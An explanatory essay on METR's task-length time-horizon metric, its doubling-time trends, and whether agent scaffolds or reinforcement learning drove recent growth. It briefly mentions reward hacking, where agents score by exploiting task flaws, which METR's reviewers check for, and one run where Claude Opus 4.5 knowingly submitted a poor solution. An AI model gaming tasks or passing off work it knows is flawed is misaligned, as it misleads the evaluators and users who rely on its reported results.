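# What METR's task-length measurements say about reinforcement learning and agent scaffolds

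## How METR measures task length

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Since March 2025 it has published a measure called the time horizon, which rates a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. In 2019 the best systems could complete tasks that take a person a couple of seconds, and in late 2026 they can complete tasks that take about a working week. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and since 2024 it has grown faster.

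People disagree about why the length of tasks AI systems can handle began to grow faster. In the same years, developers began to train models heavily with reinforcement learning, and engineers wrote better software to put around the models. Which of these caused the speedup affects what to expect and when, because better software can lengthen the horizon of a model already on sale, while a gain from training arrives only with the next model.

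A *model* is the trained neural network, such as GPT-4 or Claude Opus 4.5, which takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or run a program. A *scaffold* (or "harness") is the software that lets it do these things. It gives the model tools, controls how much of its earlier work is kept in its input, and runs the loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. Model and scaffold together make an *agent*, and METR always tests agents. *Reinforcement learning*, or RL, is training by reward. In *outcome-based* RL, the reward depends on the final result of an attempt, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers use RL to make *reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long reasoning before they answer or act.

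### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first described its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) later revised the paper, added o3 and retitled it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In its announcement of the original paper (2025), METR explained that it looked at task length because agents often seem to have the skill and knowledge for each step but fail to string many steps together.

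The original task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The remaining 66, called Software Atomic Actions or SWAA, are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, and METR needed them to measure models from before 2023. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. A program scores every task.

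METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average taken on a log scale so that one very slow person does not dominate it. This excludes many attempts, since only 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

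These professionals knew their field but had no prior context for each task, which inflates the times. Kwa and colleagues checked this with a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a freelancer or a new hire two hours, and someone who already knows the project might finish it in a fraction of that time.

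Agents then attempt the tasks. In the paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times; METR now makes six runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its measurements. METR limits each run's time and tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and where a task gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work.

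For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from likely success on short tasks to likely failure on long ones:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted to the data. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. The slope β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer.

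Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The function σ reaches 0.8 when its input is ln 4, about 1.39. On a natural log scale, the two horizons differ by ln 60 − ln 12 = ln 5, about 1.61, so β is 1.39 divided by 1.61, or about 0.86. For a four-hour task, the bracket is ln 60 − ln 240, or about −1.39. Multiplying by 0.86 gives −1.19, and σ(−1.19) is about 0.23. The agent should therefore finish nearly a quarter of four-hour tasks and fail a fifth of 12-minute tasks. The fivefold gap between the horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

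The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long an agent can work by itself. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon, where the predicted rate is 50%. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time evidently captures only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also disputes the curve's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time.

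### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots each horizon against the date on which the developer announced the model and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on a log scale represents exponential growth, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. Each horizon is measured for an agent, which is the model running in a scaffold METR chose. If later models run in better scaffolds, the line gets steeper, just as it would if the models themselves had improved faster.

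GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues report 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025, so the horizon doubled nearly twelve times in a little over six years. They estimated a doubling time of 212 days in the first version of their paper and 207 days in the revised version, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons give almost the same doubling time, 204 days. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year.

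Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon because, if the suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high together and the slope hardly changes. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supported this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times shifted by less than 10%, while the horizons were less stable.

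The seven-month trend had been running for years before the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. RL or scaffolds might explain only the steeper growth at the end. In the revised paper, o3 lies further above the long-run line than chance would readily produce (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues take this as a hint that growth was faster in 2024 and early 2025. They also expect the trend to speed up with "agency training", their name for outcome-based RL aimed at long sequences of actions.

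The size of the speedup is less certain. For 2024 models alone, the doubling time is 104 days in the first version of the paper and 143 days in the revised one, which correspond to growth of about 11-fold and 6-fold a year, respectively. Kwa and colleagues say they have low confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025, because just seven frontier models fall in that span. With so few models, one strong or weak release can substantially change the fitted trend.

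### A bigger suite, and its ceiling

By January 2026, METR had more models to fit and a new suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. The doubling times METR published for the two suites are below, in days, with 95% intervals where it gave them.

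| Models in the fit | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 (162–223) | 196, with TH1 values for the pre-2023 models |
| 2023 onward | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 | 89 |

Growth speeds up in both columns, so the acceleration does not depend on one choice of tasks, though its size partly does. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth between the columns, even though no developer retrained a model. Older models had shorter horizons on the new suite (two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%), while some recent ones had longer horizons (GPT-5 rose by 55%). METR attributes most of the change in individual horizons to the tasks and random noise, and a small share to the move to Inspect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The extra growth measured on the new suite came from neither RL nor scaffolds, so any estimate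 of their effect on growth needs to account for it.

TH1.1 was also meant to raise the ceiling on the horizons METR could measure. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, although METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent solves nearly everything in the suite, many values of h fit about equally well, and the upper end of the interval can become very high. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12 hours literally. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by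 early March she already thought that forecast was much too conservative.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its web page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current task suite. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Relying partly on some evidence from Anthropic, it judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. In November METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 and called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Researchers cannot fit a doubling time to these informed judgments.

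In response, METR introduced a third suite, TH2, with its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The headline numbers are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for the claims that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

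Those two figures fit METR's earlier measurements. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a 40-hour week takes just under three doublings, or about ten and a half months at the reported rate. METR posted its first horizon for Opus 4.5 eleven months before the update. The check is rough because the two horizons come from different task suites.

It is less clear that growth has sped up again. Newsroom America and Faisal both give four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, which makes TH2's 3.6 months look like a small further speedup. But the March 2025 figure was seven months, and four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023. TH2's 3.6 months is about 110 days, between TH1.1's 131 days for models since 2023 and its 89 days for models since 2024. On these numbers, TH2 extends the fast trend to longer tasks but does not show a new acceleration.

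The faster rate brings the forecast for a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, forward by about two years. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate, based on the long-run trend, was mid-2029. One month is about two doublings beyond one work week, and at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach it around the middle of 2027.

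## What METR's scaffold choices and comparisons show

### The scaffolds METR used

METR ran most of the models in its 2025 paper in a basic scaffold called Modular, which lets the model run Python code and Bash commands (text commands that control a Linux computer). The model writes one command, Modular executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. Modular also does simple trimming to keep the input short enough for the model to read. Kwa and colleagues used no task-specific prompts and developed their scaffolds on separate practice tasks, which lowers the risk of tuning a scaffold to the test. After moving to Inspect, METR replaced Modular with ReAct, which has nearly the same loop.

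Two early OpenAI reasoning models were exceptions. Kwa and colleagues ran o1-preview in a scaffold called Duet and o1 in one called Triframe, because the models "seemed to struggle with tool use", responding to feedback and acting as agents generally. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* (2025) reports that METR had seen this weakness when it tested o1-preview and o1-mini in August and September 2024. In basic scaffolds, the models used tools poorly but wrote coherent plans and were good at producing code in one step. In tuned scaffolds, where they advised other agents, they matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time.

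Triframe splits each action into planning, proposing and scoring, and the same model does all three. The model writes one plan, then proposes six commands. For variety, three follow the plan and three don't. The model then gives each command two scores between −2 and 2, and Triframe executes the command with the highest average. This lets the agent discard some mistakes before they do any damage, but it has to generate much more text per action.

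Kwa and colleagues did the most tuning for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about two to three engineer-weeks for each. All the other models ran in the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. More recently, METR has chosen a scaffold for each model. According to its web page, staff try a new model on a small development set and pick from options that include ReAct, Triframe and the commercial coding products Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

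### Growth in a nearly constant scaffold

These choices support the argument that most of the growth came from improvements in the models, whatever caused those improvements. METR's scaffolds stayed simple and changed little while the horizon grew many-fold, so changes in the scaffolds cannot explain most of the growth.

Anthropic's models are a good test because METR did not give them special scaffolds. On TH1, Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18 minutes, its October 2024 update 29, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, 56. Kwa and colleagues list the first three under Modular and mention no exceptions besides o1-preview and o1, which implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in Modular too. The horizon grew almost ninefold in just under a year without Duet or Triframe. It doubled every 114 days, close to METR's figure of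 109 days for all models since 2024.

Time horizons kept growing with the next models. On TH1.1, METR (2026) measured 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. The intervals are wide but do not overlap. Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct. The change of software from Vivaria to Inspect seems to have made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon in a separate check on the new tasks was 56 minutes in Vivaria and 57 in Inspect.

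METR later found a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). Even if the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the ratio between them would only fall from 5.3 to 4.3.

If the time horizon doubles every T days and a better scaffold multiplies it by k, the scaffold's effect is equivalent to T × log₂ k days of progress. A scaffold that doubled the horizon would therefore provide a one-time gain of 131 days at the TH1.1 rate since 2023. The horizon doubled 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and 6.5 times between the original GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, and Opus 4.5. Scaffolds would need to have lengthened the horizon nearly tenfold to explain half of the growth since GPT-4. That seems unlikely, because GPT-4 ran in Modular in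 the 2025 paper, and Modular and ReAct are very similar.

Scaffolds would have to improve less to explain only the speedup. The rate since 2023 produces about 1.9 more doublings over two years than the long-run rate of one every 196 days, so scaffolds that improved the horizon 3.6-fold in that time could account for the difference. The scaffolds also varied somewhat. The o1 models got more elaborate ones, and METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Choosing the better scaffold for each new model gives it an advantage that GPT-4 did not have.

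When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon on the same TH1 tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, o3's from 94 to 78, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The differences in task scores were statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3, and METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The largest change in horizon was about 1.5-fold, and the changes went in both directions, so they do not look like a steady improvement that could steepen the trend.

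### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, and many people doubted that METR's plain loops could perform as well. If the loops performed worse, METR would be underestimating recent agents. In February 2026, METR published a direct comparison.

Codex and Claude Code both have simple main loops. Codex works much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including one to keep to-do lists on long tasks. Each company has also optimized its product for its own models.

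METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its new suite, with messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left. A researcher looked for technical faults in transcripts from tasks where Claude Code and Codex did much worse than METR's scaffolds. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. It also checked all the runs for cheating.

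METR compared the scaffolds with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and recalculates the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, a nearly even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The products might have needed more tokens than METR first allowed. METR had given each model the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. When METR plotted the horizon against tokens used, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not leveled off as clearly as METR would have liked, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon barely changed.

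Judging from the transcripts, the products may have had no advantage partly because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user, for example offering to save its changes to the project's history. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of a task that limited the number of queries, it used most of the allowed queries in a script that did not print the results.

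METR lists several limits. It tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex, although the researcher doubted that the switch would more than double the horizon. METR's adaptations of the products were "rough around the edges". Prompts that discouraged agents from giving up early might have helped moderately. Some requests also timed out, but this probably had little effect.

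The comparison is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. In a post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models near the suite's ceiling, such as Opus 4.5. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but they could easily miss a gain of 20% or 30%. METR therefore concluded only that the products do not make "a huge difference" for these two models. Its earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 had also found no major improvement.

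### Post-training against scaffolding in 2024

In March 2024, before it invented the time horizon, METR directly compared the gains from further training by a model's developer with the gains from a better agent built around the model (METR, 2024). It wanted to know how much more dangerous a model could become after an evaluation. It measured success rates on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including system administration, web research and programming puzzles.

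METR measured the effect of OpenAI's post-training by running different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold. The base model, trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5% of tasks, while the post-trained June 2023 release succeeded on 30%. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as it got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

METR then kept the June 2023 release and improved the scaffold, adding tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best. This version was an early relative of Triframe. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

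The gap between 26 and 8 points may be too large. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and it picked tasks that suited agents of about this ability, which tends to exaggerate differences between them. It also expected substantial room for improvement and had not tried many obvious techniques. The comparison is a precedent for the later findings, but it does not isolate RL because METR measured the combined effect of everything OpenAI did after pretraining, and did so before the first reasoning models existed.

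METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. It was apparently harder to improve an agent much by changing its scaffold than to make it worse unintentionally.

### Benchmarks where the scaffold mattered more

METR's researchers think scaffolds matter. Kwa and colleagues write that good elicitation "can make a very large difference" to performance, and they call their horizons a reasonable lower bound. Elicitation has made a large difference on some other benchmarks.

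The most striking case is CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had tested models in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, until the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Code did far better. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team confirmed that switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. Fixing grading errors unrelated to the scaffold then raised it to 95%.

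On the logistic curve from the earlier worked example, with its slope of 0.86, going from 42% to 78% on a benchmark whose tasks are all the same length would require a horizon about six times as long. That is more than the measured gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. CORE-Bench does not measure horizons, so the conversion is crude, but an effect this large on METR's tasks would undermine the constant-scaffold argument.

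However, the older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, by almost 10 points. The scores before the grading fixes, with the figure for Opus 4.1 in Claude Code inferred from that gap, were:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Anthropic's newer model looks worse than its older one when both use CORE-Agent, but far better when both use Claude Code. Holding a scaffold constant therefore does not guarantee a fair measure of progress, because a scaffold can suit one model and hold back another. The gain in the bottom right corner requires both the new model and Claude Code, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

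The HAL team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent (62% against 44%), but so did the older Sonnet 4 (47% against 33%). If CORE-Agent hindered these models, the result is easier to reconcile with METR's, because METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold in which Opus 4.5 already worked well.

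Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, argues that published scores combine a model's ability with the effect of its scaffold. Comparing one model in a good scaffold with another in a poor one is therefore unfair, and forecasts based on such scores are distorted too. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points.

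Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this. However, the experiment differs from METR's in ways that could enlarge the gaps between scaffolds. Starace switched reasoning off for every model, so a scaffold that required a written plan may have made up for some of the missing reasoning. The ReAct agents also had different tools from the others, including a different way to search the web, which may have widened the large gap for Opus 4.7 between ReAct and the two more structured scaffolds.

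*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) found much smaller differences in success. The study ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench Pro, using three open-source coding scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Near the middle of the same logistic curve, an 8-point gain corresponds to a horizon about 1.5 times as long. With only 50 tasks, though, the study could have missed moderate effects.

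The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with some using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Each also had its own typical failures with both models. For instance, agents in OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops or run out of time, while those in Goose mostly failed through bad reasoning. When the token budget is tight, such large differences in token use can lead to differences in success, so METR's check with 32 million tokens is more important than it might seem.

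These results suggest that a badly matched scaffold can hide much of a model's ability, while well-matched ones give fairly similar success rates. A poor match at only one end of METR's trend would distort the measured growth. If Modular had held GPT-4 back, the early horizons would be too short and the growth exaggerated, but METR's 2024 attempts to improve on a basic scaffold gained GPT-4 only 8 points. If ReAct had held Opus 4.5 back, the recent horizons would be too short and the growth understated, but the Claude Code test found no sign of that.

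### Models trained for their own scaffold

The distinction between model and scaffold is less clear when a developer trains a model to work in a particular product. The model can learn the product's tools, instructions and method of tracking long tasks. It may then do worse outside that product, even though its general ability is the same. The HAL team expects such tuning to give model developers an advantage over outside companies that build scaffolds.

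OpenAI designed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for use in Codex, but METR estimated a longer time horizon for the model in METR's own scaffold. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes in that scaffold, with an interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and under an hour in Codex. METR also tried a simple scaffold with "autocompaction", which condenses earlier work when the model's input fills up. This also seemed to do worse than its main scaffold. These findings were preliminary, and METR could not use exactly the same tasks in every scaffold. METR suspected that Codex suits somewhat different workflows from the ones METR's tasks require.

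So specialized training did not make this model's performance depend on its product, at least on METR's tasks. But scaffolds can contribute to progress in ways that METR's comparisons cannot detect. If a developer builds better tools and uses them during RL, the model may learn habits that still help when METR runs it in a plain loop. METR would then measure a better model in an unchanged scaffold, even though work on scaffolds had helped produce it. The constant-scaffold argument attributes the improvement to the trained model, but it does not establish how much the training's success depended on the software around the model.

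## The case that reinforcement learning lengthened the horizon

If METR's scaffolds changed too little to explain the horizon's growth, the models must have improved, and the usual explanation is RL. Kwa and colleagues write in a paragraph of their appendix that growth since 2024 "could be explained by" agency training, which is outcome-based RL aimed at long sequences of actions.

Kwa and colleagues see two possibilities. Agency training may lengthen the horizon more efficiently than pretraining does, which would keep growth above the long-run trend. Or developers may have taken the easy gains in 2024 and 2025, in which case growth will slow once those run out. They think faster growth is more likely.

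METR offers this as a hypothesis and did not test it. A proper test would compare two copies of one pretrained model, one with agency training and one without, in the same scaffold on METR's tasks. Without that comparison, the evidence that RL lengthened the horizon is indirect.

### Small gains in reliability over many steps

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict text, while outcome-based RL makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. An agent that runs a broken command can still earn the reward if it reads the error message and tries something else, but not if it keeps running the same command. RL on whole attempts should therefore teach models to recover from mistakes as well as to make fewer of them.

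Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and it succeeds on each with probability p. Its chance of finishing is pⁿ, which equals one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln p. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that length rises to about 138 steps, and the chance of finishing the 69-step task rises from 50% to 71%. A gain of half a percentage point would be hard to detect on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent has an even chance of finishing.

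Recovering from errors works the same way. If the agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps ruin the attempt, and the 50% length is again 138 steps. If it repairs 90% of them, the length is about 693 steps. A model could in principle lengthen its horizon tenfold without making fewer errors.

Long tasks also make RL harder. A single reward at the end of an attempt gives little information about which of several hundred actions helped, and each attempt takes more computation. This difficulty is one reason to doubt that RL can keep lengthening the horizon at the same rate.

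### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies this idea to METR's data. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Its success rate then falls with task length as a radioactive isotope decays:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord found that this curve fits METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has one more parameter, but did not formally compare the two.

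The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, of the 50% horizon, which makes the 50% horizon about 3.1 times as long. METR found it to be four to six times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version of METR's paper gave horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, and Ord considers this fourfold gap within the margin of error. GPT-5 fits less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the model predicts 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizons are all shorter than predicted, but these errors are not independent, because every agent faced largely the same tasks.

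Ord suggests that the gap may be too wide because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 270 minutes on the rest. Over the whole suite, its 50% horizon is about 75 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 19 minutes, a fourfold gap, even though its failure rate is constant within every task. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon support this explanation.

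The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has since widened. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at about 12 hours and 70 minutes respectively, a tenfold difference. If RL had cut the failure rate equally on all tasks, both horizons would have grown at the same rate, as they did up to early 2025. Perhaps recent training has helped much more with some kinds of long task than with others. But METR's suite has few tasks around 12 hours long, so the true gap could be much smaller.

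Ord's model explains why a modest improvement in reliability can double the horizon, whatever produced the improvement. Like RL, more pretraining or better tools could lower the failure rate per minute, so showing that RL lengthened the horizon requires evidence that models improved in the particular ways RL would improve them.

### How GPT-4 and o1 failed

Kwa and colleagues looked for such changes by reading transcripts. They randomly sampled failed runs, 31 by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by the reasoning model o1, and assigned each failure a main cause.

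| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental math or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated failed actions, such as rerunning the same broken command, fell from 12 to 2. A drop this large is unlikely to occur by chance, even in samples this small, and is what we would expect if RL had taught o1 to recover from errors.

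Premature abandonment, in which the agent stops midway and submits a nonsensical or unchecked answer, doubled from 8 failures for GPT-4 to 16 for o1. Much of this rise is because o1 had fewer failures from repeated actions, so other kinds of failure made up a larger share of its total. Excluding repeated actions, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%). Kwa and colleagues also point out that o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

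The comparison is consistent with the RL view but cannot establish it, because the two models came out about a year apart and may differ in pretraining as well as in RL. They also ran in different scaffolds, GPT-4 in Modular and o1 in Triframe. Triframe's scoring step can discard a useless repeated action before the agent takes it.

Models had also started getting better at recovering from mistakes before reasoning models existed. Kwa and colleagues date the change to GPT-4o, from May 2024. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a misplaced backslash and gave up after many attempts to fix it. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet botched several edits to a file, then rewrote the whole file correctly. Neither is a reasoning model. If RL taught Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recover this way, Anthropic was using RL to teach recovery before it released a reasoning model.

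GPT-4o and o1 are a more closely matched pair. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calls GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1. It attributes o1's much better math and science scores to RL training on reasoning rather than to a large increase in training compute. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 39 minutes for o1, released seven months later. That is about two doublings, compared with one expected from the long-run trend.

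Some of the extra doubling may come from Triframe, from the weeks METR spent tuning o1's scaffold, and from the tasks themselves. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the increase from GPT-4o to o1 falls within that easier range. However, the horizon also grew quickly above that range, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

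### When progress sped up

The timing of the speedup in AI progress also suggests that RL contributed. Epoch AI says the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing focus on RL. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which is 130 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Epoch AI also found a smaller speedup of 40% in METR's horizons, starting in October 2024.

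October fits well with OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024, while April is five months too early. Such dates are imprecise, but models without long reasoning also seem to have sped up. In later data from Epoch AI, the best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among the others. The 6 averages two very different years. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score among non-reasoning models rose only from 126.2 to 126.5. Over the next year it rose 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

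The early scores are uncertain by about five points, so the flat year may be partly noise. If the change is real, reasoning training cannot fully explain it. Some observers suspect that Anthropic had already used RL on programming tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at them. RL could then still explain the change, but their suspicion is a guess.

The same index allows a cleaner comparison than any in METR's data, though it doesn't measure time horizons. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the base model of its V3, largely with RL. V3 scores 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. Non-reasoning models, which improve by 6 points a year, would need about 13 months to gain as much. R1 also writes far more text before it answers, so the gain reflects both RL and extra inference compute.

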